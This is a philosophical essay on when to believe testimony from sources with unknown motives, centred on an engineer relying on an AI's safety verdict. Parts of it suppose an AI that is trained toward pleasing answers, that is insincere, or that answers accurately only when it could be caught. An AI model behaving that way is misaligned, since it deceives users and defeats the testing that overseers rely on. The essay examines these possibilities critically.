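# Believing What an AI Says When Its Motives Are Unknown: The Epistemology of Testimony from Interested Sources

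## What testimony is and what can go wrong with it

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, testimony is a statement offered as true, which a hearer may believe because the speaker said it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, so a bus driver who announces the next stop is testifying. People would know very little without testimony. Hardly anyone has watched blood circulate or surveyed a coastline, and nobody remembers their own date of birth. But speakers can lie or be wrong, and hearers usually have no practical way to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) calls this the Vulnerability Problem.

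An engineer maintains the program that controls the pressure valves in a chemical plant. She has written a change to the program and asks an AI system whether it is safe. The system says yes. She cannot check the answer, because the program is too large to reason through by hand and trying the change on the running plant is the risk she wants to avoid. She also doesn't know what the system's training has led it to aim at. It may aim at correct answers about control programs, or at answers that people like to receive, which would often be the same. Should she believe what it told her?

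The engineer's position is most like that of a used-car buyer who asks the salesman about the brakes. This is a favourite example of the philosopher Justin McBrayer, whose *Caveat Auditor* (2024) argues that conflicts of interest matter far more than a speaker's authority when a hearer decides whether to take the speaker's word. *Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest* (Brecka, 2024), a reply to McBrayer, describes the conflict on the car lot. The salesman wants the highest price, the buyer wants to know the car's condition, and the salesman gets closer to his goal when the buyer fails. The salesman is an interested source, meaning one that gains or loses by what the hearer comes to believe, whether or not the belief is true. The buyer's one advantage over the engineer is knowing what the salesman wants.

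### Believing something because someone said it

Philosophers disagree about how narrowly to define testimony. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book did much to revive the subject, required that the statement be evidence for what it states, that the speaker have the competence or credentials to make it, and that it bear on a question somebody needs settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reports an objection to this definition. If someone whom everybody knows to be incompetent on the subject announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time, the speaker seems to have testified, even though the announcement is no evidence. The objection is a good reason to keep the definition broad when studying sources that may be bad, because a definition that admits only competent speakers would not count bad testimony as testimony.

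The words "because the speaker said it" do need to stay. Kant imagined a man who packs a suitcase in front of someone to make them think he is leaving. He deceives, but he has told nobody anything. Another case comes from the philosopher Paul Grice: a speaker who lays out a logical argument wants the audience to accept the conclusion because the premises support it, and trust in the speaker is beside the point. So if the AI system printed a proof that the change was safe, and the engineer followed every line, her belief would rest on the proof. In the case as described she has only the answer. (Whether a machine can be a speaker in the full sense is a separate dispute, and she has to decide what to believe either way.)

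### Sincerity and competence

A car buyer who knows that the salesman said the brakes are in good condition does not yet know that they are. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) asks what a hearer must add to "the speaker asserted P" to conclude "P", and looks for the least demanding addition that is sufficient.

A hearer needs a further premise to get from "this speaker asserts P" to P. Fricker looks for this premise in two facts about the speaker. The utterance must be sincere, meaning that the speaker believes what it asserts. The speaker must also be competent on the matter, meaning that if the speaker were sincerely to assert P on this occasion, P would be true. Together with the assertion, these two conditions entail P. The simpler premise "if this speaker asserts P, then P" would also allow the inference, but its truth may have nothing to do with the speaker. On the standard logical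 reading, a statement of that form is true whenever its second half is true. A buyer whose own mechanic has already passed the brakes therefore knows that it is true of the salesman, and of everyone else, without having learned anything about any of them.

Both conditions are narrower than the everyday idea of a trustworthy person. A habitual liar can be sincere about the time of day. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Joan, who can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The paper uses benevolence where Fricker uses sincerity, and it counts both malice and indifference as failures of benevolence. This broader condition is useful to the engineer because an answer produced without regard to its truth is no more use to her than a lie.

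A true statement can come from a speaker who fails these conditions. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a normally reliable man, Fred, who tells his friend Wilma that Barney has spent all day at a conference. Fred made this up for his own reasons, but by luck Barney was there. Wilma's belief is true, but Goldberg argues convincingly that she does not know where Barney was.

### Why the two failures look different

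Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is a bigger worry than incompetence. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we should benefit even from relying blindly on their competence. But hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the hearer and do best to choose whatever statement is most likely to produce it, true or false. They add that when a truth and a falsehood would serve equally well, the truth is generally easier to manage. If that is right, we should expect a deceiver to tell the truth most of the time and lie when the truth would work against the deceiver's aims.

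Two sources can be equally accurate overall and still expose a hearer to different risks, as some invented figures show. Suppose a lot holds 100 cars, 20 of them with bad brakes. A careless salesman gets one car in ten wrong, whatever its condition, so he calls 2 of the bad cars good and 8 of the good cars bad. A dishonest salesman knows the condition of every car but lies about half of the bad ones, so he calls 10 bad cars good and no good cars bad. Each man describes 90 of the 100 cars correctly. But of the 74 cars that the careless man calls good, 2 have bad brakes, or one in 37. Of the 90 that the dishonest man calls good, 10 do, or one in nine. A buyer who picks a car at random from those called good is therefore about four times as likely to get bad brakes from the dishonest man.

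The usual remedies for incompetence also work badly against insincerity. Asking three more people helps if their mistakes are independent, but does little if all three earn the same commission. Seeking out an expert can backfire. According to Brecka, McBrayer argues that expertise makes a speaker with opposed interests less trustworthy, because an expert is better equipped to deceive. A good track record is also weaker evidence against insincerity. Suppose the AI system has correctly answered a thousand questions that the engineer could check. If her only worry is that it is weak at control programs, that record is good evidence about the next question of the same kind. If she worries that the system aims at something else, the record is much weaker evidence, because those are the questions on which she would have caught a false answer.

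This contrast is only a tendency. A mechanic with a faulty gauge, for example, may always err in the seller's favour. Interests can also influence a speaker unconsciously. Brecka mentions a politician who spreads falsehoods in favour of a corporation that funds her campaign, and she need not have decided to mislead anyone. If she has come to believe what she says, she is sincere by Fricker's test, but her errors still favour her interests. A hearer therefore has reason to care about the pattern of a source's errors even when nobody is lying. So the engineer can worry about how training has affected the system's answers without first settling whether the system could intend to deceive her.

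### Justification, entitlement and defeat

Wilma's belief about Barney shows that a belief needs more than truth. Justification is the support that makes a belief proper to hold, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives the example of a detective who believes that Smith committed a murder because his fingerprints were on the weapon and he had a motive. She can give these reasons if anyone challenges her.

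People hold many ordinary beliefs without being able to give reasons for them. Someone who remembers eating breakfast this morning may have no argument for it, and the belief seems no worse for that. Entitlement is a right to hold a belief without being able to cite reasons for it, much as a citizen can have the right to vote without having earned it or even knowing about it. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled, other things equal, to rely on perception, memory and the word of others. Many writers use "justified" both for beliefs supported by reasons the person can cite and for beliefs the person is entitled to hold, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* treat the difference as unimportant to the general debate. It may matter to the engineer, because she has few reasons to cite and a right that requires none would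 help her a good deal.

Either kind of standing can be lost. A defeater is a reason that removes the justification for a belief. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, describe a woman who sees what looks like an apple, picks it up, and finds that it has the weight and texture of polished rock. She now has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think her belief is false. Someone who sees an object that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it has an undercutting defeater. The object may well be red, but its looking red no longer shows that it is. The salesman's commission works like the red light. It doesn't change the condition of the brakes, but it makes his word a poor guide to them. Brecka accordingly takes a conflict of interest to be an undercutting defeater in most cases. For the engineer, a simulation in which a valve jams would rebut the system's answer, while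 learning that the system had been rewarded in training for approving changes would undercut it.

A psychological defeater is one the hearer has in mind. Someone who believes that a friend is an unreliable witness, for example, has a psychological defeater for what the friend says and is not justified in accepting it. A normative defeater is one the hearer ought to have noticed, whether or not they did. Brecka imagines a buyer on a car lot who meets a man wearing the employees' hat and shirt. The man has been discussing sales with other customers, but the buyer, who likes to see the best in people, decides he is a helpful passer-by and believes him about the brakes. The buyer's belief is unjustified, even without any doubts, because the signs that the man works there should have raised some.

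Graham and Lyons point out that "normative defeater" covers two different lapses. One is failing to draw the conclusion from evidence one already has, like a patient who ignores an optometrist's warning that her eyesight is unreliable. The other is failing to look at evidence one should have looked at, such as a letter under the doormat. An engineer who never opened the developer's published test results would be guilty of the second. Jennifer Lackey, the philosopher who distinguished psychological from normative defeaters, defines both in ways that Graham and Lyons reject. One of their complaints is that, on her account, a belief produced by wishful thinking or a brain tumour could destroy the justification of a well-supported one. That is a fair complaint about the theory, but the engineer still seems to have made a mistake.

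### The stranger, the salesman and the engineer

The two main positions on testimony, reductionism and anti-reductionism, go back to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid, respectively. Suppose a stranger tells a football fan that her team won last night. Reductionists think she is justified in believing this only if she has positive reasons to think the stranger is reliable, and those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists think she needs no such reasons and may believe the stranger unless there is reason not to.

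Reductionists argue that their opponents' view permits gullibility, and anti-reductionists reply that requiring reasons for trust would leave people with hardly any knowledge. The two camps can agree about the salesman, because both must count his commission as a reason for the buyer to doubt him. They disagree when the hearer has no reason either to trust or to doubt the speaker. How often that happens depends on what the hearer knows about the source's interests, and there are three situations to distinguish.

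In the first situation, the hearer knows that the source is disinterested. Asking a stranger for the time, directions or a match result comes close to this, because the hearer knows something about people in general even when she knows nothing about this person. Few people gain by lying about a score, and Burge calls lying for the fun of it "a form of craziness". In the second situation, the hearer knows that the source is interested, as the buyer does. This is uncomfortable, but she can still learn from the source. A buyer who knows that the salesman wants to sell the car can discount his praise and still believe him when he admits that the clutch is worn.

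In the third situation, the source's motives are unknown, so the hearer cannot tell whether it is interested or in which direction. In another of Brecka's cases, a man on the lot, in ordinary clothes and with no sign of working there, says that the brakes are good. He is a salesman, but for all the buyer can tell he might be another customer.

McBrayer recommends more trust when a speaker's incentives align with the hearer's goals, less when they conflict, and a middling level when they do neither. The middling level does not suit a source whose motives are unknown, because that source may have a large stake in the answer. The engineer cannot make the buyer's correction, because she does not know whether a misdirected system would favour "safe" or "unsafe". Her knowledge of people does not obviously help her either, since it is knowledge of how people grow up, what they are ashamed of and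 what they stand to lose by lying.

The engineer is in the third situation, which is the subject from here on. Fricker distinguishes conditions that are strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from conditions that only raise the question of whether she is. If only strong evidence can cancel a default right to believe, the engineer is still entitled to believe the system, because she has no evidence against it. If raising the question is enough, her ignorance of the system's aims may already have cancelled that right.

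## Whether what an AI says counts as testimony

Anti-reductionists defend a default right to believe testimony. If the system's "yes" is not testimony, that right may never have covered it, in which case there was no right for the engineer's ignorance of the system's aims to cancel. She would then have to treat the answer like a reading on a pressure gauge and ask what grounds she has for relying on the system that produced it.

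Philosophers have mostly assumed that only people testify. Lackey restricts testimony to persons because persons, unlike other sources of belief, have intentions, desires and motives. Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". But as Freiman and Miller point out in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Fricker also holds that a traveller who discovers that a machine is announcing the departure times still has just as much reason to believe them. An output can therefore be worth believing even if it isn't testimony. The engineer shouldn't expect classifying the output to settle her question, though it may affect which doubts occur to her.

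### Whether a chatbot can assert

Anything that can testify can assert, so writers on AI have mostly argued about assertion. A sentence can be produced without being asserted, as two examples from Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) show. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing, and neither have ants whose trails happen to spell out the sentence in the sand.

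Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that they are partly for representing how things are. The agents who deal with the speaker must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A pre-trained language model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text, fails the first requirement because its outputs function to be probable, and a probable sentence can be false. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on the kinds of response they want. If they fine-tune it for correctness, its outputs may acquire a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction it.

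Williams and Bayne set out the three parts of Butlin and Viebahn's notion of a sanction. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and fine-tuning on human ratings makes a chatbot responsive to what people think of its answers. To show why this isn't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds, yet it seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current systems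 meet either condition.

This matters to the engineer whatever she thinks of the definition. A human consultant who calls a dangerous change safe risks losing their reputation, and clients rely on that. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, she can't rely on the system to mind losing credibility. But a system that did mind would have a stake in seeming right to her, which would give it no reason to be accurate when she could never find out whether it was right. So minding the loss of credibility would make the system a full speaker but could also make it an interested source.

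Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions deserves more respect than it usually gets. People keep using chatbots because the outputs are informative often enough, which suggests that informing people is part of their function. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. When users complain that a chatbot "hallucinates", they mean that it presented a falsehood as fact, and they don't make that complaint about a false sentence in a short story they asked for. Unlike a thermometer or a talking clock, a chatbot will also usually explain and defend a claim when a user challenges it, and withdraw the claim if the challenge is good.

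They find the objections weighty too. One is that a speaker has to understand what it says, and a system that has learned from text alone may have no grasp of what "red" or "feathery" refers to. Another is that to assert something, a speaker must be able to believe or disbelieve it and must intend to say it. Grice's account also requires the speaker to intend that the hearer form a belief, recognise this intention, and form the belief partly because of that recognition. A system with no conception of other minds could have none of these intentions. The last objection is that the norms of assertion must apply to the speaker, and the argument about sanctions is one version of it.

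Williams and Bayne take a position between the two. A toddler asked what she did today may say "zoo!". It is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, since she only partly understands the word, only partly grasps what her listener knows, and has no reputation to protect. They call her a proto-asserter, someone who has some of the features of assertion, or has them in a limited way, and they put current chatbots in the same category. A blind person can partly understand "red" from how the word connects with others, so a language model might too, and many systems now also take in images and sound. Williams and Bayne cite experiments that Marks and Tegmark published in 2024 on two LLaMA language models as evidence of states that resemble beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found directions in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted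 the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false.

Proto-assertion is a sensible description of chatbots, and I see no good argument that assertion must be all or nothing. It is less useful as a guide to belief, though, because several of the features that bring a system closer to full assertion have little to do with accuracy. Being able to defend its answers fluently makes a system more like a human speaker, but if it would defend "unsafe" just as fluently, the engineer learns nothing from the defence. The experiments by Marks and Tegmark bear more directly on her problem. If a system has an internal state that tracks truth, its output could in principle depart from that state, which is what insincerity in a machine would look like.

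Another way to find a full speaker is to look to the people behind the machine. The philosopher Philip Nickel, writing about artificial speech in 2013, compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. The girl speaks, but her father is responsible for what she says. On this proxy model, the AI system would be passing on its developer's word. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's place. No one at the company thought of the sentence "this change is safe", and no one there has heard of the valves. The model works better where an organisation has adopted a machine's outputs as its own, as when a police department lets a system issue traffic fines. If the plant's software supplier had endorsed the system's safety verdicts in advance, the engineer could take "safe" as the supplier's word, but she has no such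 endorsement. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr 2025) concludes that proxy accounts leave nobody responsible for what chatbots say, so either chatbots do not speak or the notion of responsibility has to become broader.

### The argument from respect

The arguments so far concern what kind of mind a speaker needs, but Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from what people in a conversation owe each other. The paper uses "assertion" only for transmitting knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry, and it grants that a machine might transmit knowledge in some other way.

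A cooperative speaker takes proper account of the hearer's goal when deciding what to say, and acts accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect. In a joint project that depends on cooperation, this respect must be mutual, because someone who benefits from it without returning it is free-riding. You owe a person an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it something, so it has none and cannot be a cooperative speaker. Assertion in the strict sense requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, so present-day language models cannot assert.

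Some people feel that they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to video-game players who dislike hurting a virtual dog although they know it isn't a dog, which seems a fair account of the feeling. I am less convinced by the step from "you owe it nothing" to "it has no respect for you". According to the paper, the obligation plausibly depends on a kind of vulnerability, since disrespect can make a person feel small. But the paper defines respect as a disposition to weigh something properly and act on it, and a system might have that disposition towards the engineer's goal without being vulnerable. She could then owe it nothing, and its answers would still be directed at getting things right for her.

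Almotahari's reply is that creating a claim to be respected in return is part of what discursive respect is, so a disposition that created no such claim would be something else. That may be right, but then the engineer needs only the disposition, not the respect. The fact that she owes the system nothing is not evidence that it lacks that disposition.

The paper's account of hearers is more useful to the engineer. Almotahari holds that learning that a speaker was not being cooperative undermines the justification the speaker's assertion would otherwise give. The hearer may still gain knowledge if she has independent evidence that the speaker's words were reliable anyway. The paper presents this argument as neutral between reductionism and anti-reductionism, because the argument concerns speakers and those views concern hearers. I doubt that it is neutral in practice. If the engineer accepts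 that no present-day language model is a cooperative speaker, she already has the undermining information about every answer a model gives her. She will then need independent evidence each time, which is very nearly what reductionists demand.

### Reliable words without a full speaker

Even if an AI system asserts nothing, its answer may still have value, and a case of Lackey's helps to show why. A creationist teacher teaches her class the theory of evolution. She doesn't believe the theory, so she doesn't know it, but Lackey holds that she can still testify to it and that her pupils can learn it from her. Freiman and Miller report that the philosopher Billy Wheeler responds to this case by asking why an instrument can't testify, if a testifier need not believe what she says.

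The teacher fails Fricker's sincerity condition because she asserts what she does not believe, yet she is a good source. Something other than her beliefs keeps her words accurate, presumably the curriculum and her willingness to stick to it. A pupil who discovered that she disbelieved the lesson, and knew nothing about the curriculum, would have good reason to doubt her. The engineer can stop asking what the system believes, or whether it believes anything, if she can find something that keeps its answers accurate, as the curriculum does for the teacher's.

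Freiman and Miller propose the term quasi-testimony for machine output that works like testimony for the hearer although the machine is not a full speaker. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one. For output to count as quasi-testimony, designers must have built the machine to produce it in a way that the hearer experiences as similar enough to human testimony. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm derived from, or similar enough to, the norm that would govern a person's testimony in that setting. A date stamp on a photograph qualifies because people read it as "someone took this picture on this date", but an MRI scan doesn't because it isn't linguistic.

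They also list differences between people and machines that justify the prefix "quasi". Machines, they wrote, do not joke and cannot easily leave the context they were programmed for. Chatbots have since made both claims outdated. Their claim that machines make different mistakes from people has held up better. A payment system once charged a driver 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol, which no human cashier would do. The engineer has spent years learning what human programmers get wrong, but she can't assume that this experience will help her spot an AI system's mistakes.

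The answer about the valves certainly resembles what a colleague would say, but whether it is quasi-testimony also depends on a norm, presumably something like "call a change safe only if you have good grounds to". If an output must meet the norm to qualify, the engineer has to know that the answer is well grounded before she can call it quasi-testimony, and by then the label is of no use to her. Freiman and Miller allow that a date stamp can be false, so they may mean only that the norm must apply to the output. In that case she can call the answer quasi-testimony straight away, but a baseless answer would also qualify.

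Two later papers by Freiman propose new categories for chatbot output. One of them, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman 2023), argues that accounts of instruments cover needles, lights and other signs but hardly address sentences, while accounts of testimony assume that the testifier is human. The paper introduces "technology-based beliefs", which people form on the basis of sentences from a non-human source. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that a category of belief should come with some account of when such beliefs are justified. The engineer could raise the same objection, since she can agree that her belief about the valves would be technology-based and still have no idea whether to hold it.

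Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, goes further and gives conditions for an AI's output to count as testimony. The output must express a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved, which excludes a text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud. The hearer must also experience the output much as she would experience a person telling her the same thing. Under this definition, if these conditions hold and the proposition is true, the hearer has knowledge.

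Taken literally, the definition is far too generous, because a belief can be true by luck, as Wilma's was. It would mean that a program that replied "safe" to every question gave the engineer knowledge whenever the change happened to be safe. A more charitable reading is that the definition sorts knowledge people have on other grounds, and Freiman leaves trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the technology. But the condition about experience should still make the engineer wary. Designers can strengthen the resemblance to a human speaker with a face, a calm voice, or text that appears slowly as if someone were typing it. These features may make her readier to believe the answer, though they have no bearing on whether the valves are safe.

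Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that talking to a chatbot is a form of make-believe. The user imagines that the machine is a speaker, as an audience imagines that a banana is a dagger when an actor stabs Caesar with it. The account is meant to explain how people can learn from chatbot output that, on most theories of meaning, ought to be meaningless. Chatbots intend nothing by their words and follow no linguistic conventions, and they may lack the right causal connections to the things the words refer to. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory's account also applies to Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who in the 1960s asked him to leave the room while she typed to his therapist program ELIZA, although she had watched him write it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, but on Mallory's account she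 was pretending.

People can learn about the real world from a game of make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot can learn where it is by imagining Italy as a boot, because the coast really has that shape. Williams and Bayne complain that make-believe puts chatbots on a level with calculators. That is a reasonable complaint about what chatbots are, but the engineer has a more practical concern. Her game, in which an expert tells her that the change is safe, will teach her about the valves only if the system's output depends on the valves in the right way. Mallory says openly that different chatbots deserve different levels of credence, but leaves the question of how much each deserves to others. The game also carries a risk. The engineer probably imagines an honest expert, since she would have little reason to consult a dishonest one, and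 she may then feel that she has settled the question of honesty when she has only imagined an answer.

### Reading the answer like a gauge

The engineer could drop the imaginary expert and treat the system as a piece of equipment. Goldberg, who told the story of Fred and Wilma, thinks that relying on a thermometer is only as good as your own grounds for relying on it, such as its track record or your reasons for trusting the manufacturer. But when a person tells you something, the quality of your belief depends partly on how well that person formed theirs. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Freiman discusses, similarly holds that people earn the right to assume an instrument is reliable by using it and finding that it works.

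Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the hearer treats the output, regardless of what kind of thing the source is. A hearer who takes a statement at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who infers something else from it regards the source as an instrument. Suppose a man sees every colour reversed and says that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can infer that the sky is blue. By this standard, the buyer who discounts the salesman's praise is also using him as an instrument.

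An instrument needs to be stable. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast and can still tell the time from it, which would be impossible if the clock were sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. A belief that someone draws from an instrument is justified if the instrument is stable, the user has good reason to think so, and the user has a reliable way to get from the output to the belief. Chatbots can meet this standard even when they often make mistakes. Iizuka found that ChatGPT mistranslated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese in recurring ways, so a user who knew the pattern could put the right word back. Users can also ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly with small changes, which would be rude to do to a person, and share what they find with each other.

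For people who take the output at face value, Iizuka offers a model of how a hearer might filter true statements from false ones. Let *a* be the probability that a statement from the source is true, and let *b* be the probability that the hearer judges a statement correctly, believing it if true and ignoring it if false. The probability that a statement is true, given that she believes it, is then *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9. Out of 100 statements, 60 are true and she believes 54 of them, while 40 are false and she believes 4. So 54 of the 58 statements she believes are true, or about 93 per cent, although the source is right only 60 per cent of the time.

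The engineer cannot expect the same benefit. She cannot tell a true answer about this program from a false one, so her *b* is about 0.5. She would believe 30 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones, so only 60 per cent of what she believes would be true, as it would be without filtering. The model also assumes that she is as good at rejecting falsehoods as she is at accepting truths, which is doubtful if the source produces falsehoods that people tend to accept. If she believes nine in ten of both the true and the false statements, her filtering again does not improve on 60 per cent.

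Treating the system as an instrument looks more promising, because she can test it. She could submit old changes whose results she knows, or plant faults and see whether the system finds them. If it consistently called one in fifty faulty changes safe, she would have an error rate she could use. But she plants faults that she understands, and the change she is worried about lies outside that range. She has to assume that the system behaves there as it did in her tests.

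### Whether an instrument can be insincere

That assumption comes easily with a pressure gauge, which has no motive to deceive. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this contrast to explain why a machine's assertions were not genuine. In the simple machine he described, the internal state directly determined what was printed, so a false statement was a breakdown. The machine could not try to make people believe one thing while it believed another, because nobody had given it a way to do so.

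Calling the AI system an instrument doesn't change how it works. It still aims at whatever its training led it to aim at, and the same process still produces the answer "safe". The label seems to spare the engineer half of her problem because she has to ask whether a person is sincere and competent, but only whether a gauge is accurate. If she stops asking about sincerity because instruments have none, though, that question remains unanswered.

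A defender of the instrument view can reply that instruments often mislead people systematically and that engineers know how to deal with it. Freiman and Miller point out that car makers design speedometers to show more than the true speed, for reasons of safety and liability, and that a recorded voice telling a caller she is third in the queue may be giving a number the designers chose to keep her on the line. Nickel counts such output as insincere speech when a designer knows that a machine's function is to report the truth and deliberately programs it to do otherwise. The motive here is the designer's, and the machine need not have one. A driver can correct for the speedometer's bias by comparing it with a satellite navigation device, without considering whether anyone is sincere.

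I think this reply is half right, in that the engineer doesn't need to find a liar inside the machine. Suppose that each press of the thermometer's button shifts its scale a little, and that people press it whenever they dislike a reading, whether or not the reading is wrong. Before long the thermometer will show the temperatures people like, and its errors will follow its users' wishes even though it has no beliefs or motives. A language model that learns from human ratings could go wrong in the same way, since raters can mark down only the errors they notice.

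But correcting a biased instrument requires a fair sample of its readings. The driver's comparison works because the speedometer exaggerates in the same way whether or not she is checking it. If it read correctly whenever it was connected to a garage's test equipment and exaggerated only on the road, the garage could test it a thousand times and learn nothing about the bias. Ordinary faults, such as a worn spring or a badly printed scale, seldom depend on whether a mechanic is present. A good track record is weak evidence of sincerity because a deceiver responds to being checked. So when the engineer calls the system an instrument and relies on her tests, she is assuming that its errors do not depend on whether anyone could catch them. She can defend that assumption for a pressure gauge, because she knows how gauges work and nothing in one could make such a difference, but she is unsure whether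 it holds for the AI system.

She might ask the manufacturer, as people usually do when they doubt an instrument. Freiman and Miller stress that instruments are reliable only because people design, calibrate and maintain them, and those people can often explain what a reading depends on. The speedometer's maker chose the exaggeration and could tell a driver exactly how large it is. The AI system's developer wrote no rule for when to answer "safe". It rewarded some answers over others, and training produced some rule. If she asks what that rule is, the developer may only be able to guess, even if it answers honestly.

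## Reductionism and the demand for independent reasons

Reductionists think every hearer should look for her own reasons to trust a source, as an engineer does when she tests an AI system before believing it. Hume took up the subject in 1748 to ask whether anyone should believe reports of miracles.

### Why Hume believed witnesses

In *Of Miracles*, Hume starts from the principle that we learn which things go together only from experience, and he applies it to testimony. We believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. We have also found that people have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. Without this experience, according to Hume, we would have no confidence in testimony at all.

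How confident we should be depends on how regular our experience has been and on the kind of report. If a hundred observations support a conclusion and fifty go against it, we should be unsure, but if only one goes against it, we can be fairly confident. Hume's example of a poor kind of report is village gossip about marriages. It isn't unlikely that two villagers would marry, but people enjoy spreading such gossip so much that no sensible person believes it without confirmation.

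Hume says we doubt witnesses who contradict each other, who are few or of doubtful character, who hesitate or insist too strongly, or who "have an interest in what they affirm". He treats interest as one more circumstance that experience has taught us to weigh, with no special rule of its own, and it can weaken a report or destroy its force. The best witnesses, he adds, have a reputation to lose and speak about events so public that any lie would come out. The false prophet Alexander succeeded by avoiding such exposure, beginning his career in remote Paphlagonia, where people were ready to believe him, and keeping away from the philosophers of Athens.

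The engineer is in much the same position as the people of Paphlagonia, since she cannot check what the system tells her about the valves. Hume bases trust in witnesses on knowledge of human nature, but that knowledge may be as little help in judging a language model as life in a hot country was to his Indian prince in judging reports of frost. Hume thought the prince was right to want strong evidence before believing that water could turn solid.

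### What the hearer must have

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an exact modern version of the demand. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if she (a) has positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, for thinking the testimony reliable, and (b) has no undefeated defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that other evidence has left unanswered. Anti-reductionists accept (b), so the dispute is about (a). The word "ultimately" makes (a) strict, since a letter of reference helps only if the hearer's grounds for trusting its writer rest in the end on something other than people's word.

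Reductionists think that without (a), a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger as long as nothing counted against the blog. Paul Faulkner adds that testimony comes from people, who can lie, unlike the objects we see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that fakes can deceive the eye too, yet nobody asks for proof that an apple is genuine before believing there is an apple on the table. This shows that deception is not peculiar to testimony, but false statements are far more common than fake apples, and Fricker's argument depends on how common they are. If a significant share of things of some kind lack a feature, it is irrational to infer that one of them has it just because it is of that kind.

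Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons should show. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. On their view, if a friend says he has a puppy, you can infer that he probably does, because most of what people say is true. C. A. J. Coady raised two objections to this view in 1992, and few philosophers now defend Hume's position in full.

One objection is that the evidence is circular. Someone who checks Alice's reports against Bill's needs a reason to trust Bill and, if that reason comes from Carly, a reason to trust Carly. The chain either returns to Alice or never ends. Hume's wording obscures this problem, because "our observation" of how truthful people are could mean what each person has observed or what people have observed collectively. The collective evidence is much larger, but each of us knows about nearly all of it from testimony.

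Keeping to what one person has observed avoids the circle, but leaves very little evidence. Coady remarks, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most of us have not examined a fair sample of the laws of the land or made the observations that show the stars to be far away. A global reductionist could answer that a sample doesn't have to cover everything, and that by adulthood a person has checked thousands of small reports, such as that dinner is ready or that the bus has gone. But these reports are a poor sample, because people who are right about dinner may be unreliable about medicine. Fricker concludes that testimony is too mixed a category for a hearer to learn much from its overall reliability.

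### Fricker's local version

Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless but thinks this doesn't matter, because a hearer never has to decide whether to believe testimony in general, only whether this speaker is sincere and competent about this matter now. The hearer can often find that out. Even if most testimony were true, that would not justify believing a particular speaker whose circumstances were suspicious.

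Local reductionism also allows a looser sense of "independent". For Fricker, evidence about a speaker is not circular if it does not rely on that speaker's own testimony. It can include other people's testimony, because she is not trying to justify a person's whole set of beliefs from outside. The engineer could therefore use a colleague's report about the AI system. The strict condition would exclude that report unless the engineer could trace her trust in the colleague back to something she had observed.

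Fricker asks fairly little of hearers. They must monitor a speaker for signs of dishonesty throughout the conversation, but they need not investigate everyone. They can do much of this monitoring without being aware of it. If no signs of dishonesty appear, they may take the speaker to be sincere. They may also assume competence on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name or what she had for breakfast, because people are nearly always right about these. On anything harder, they need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities.

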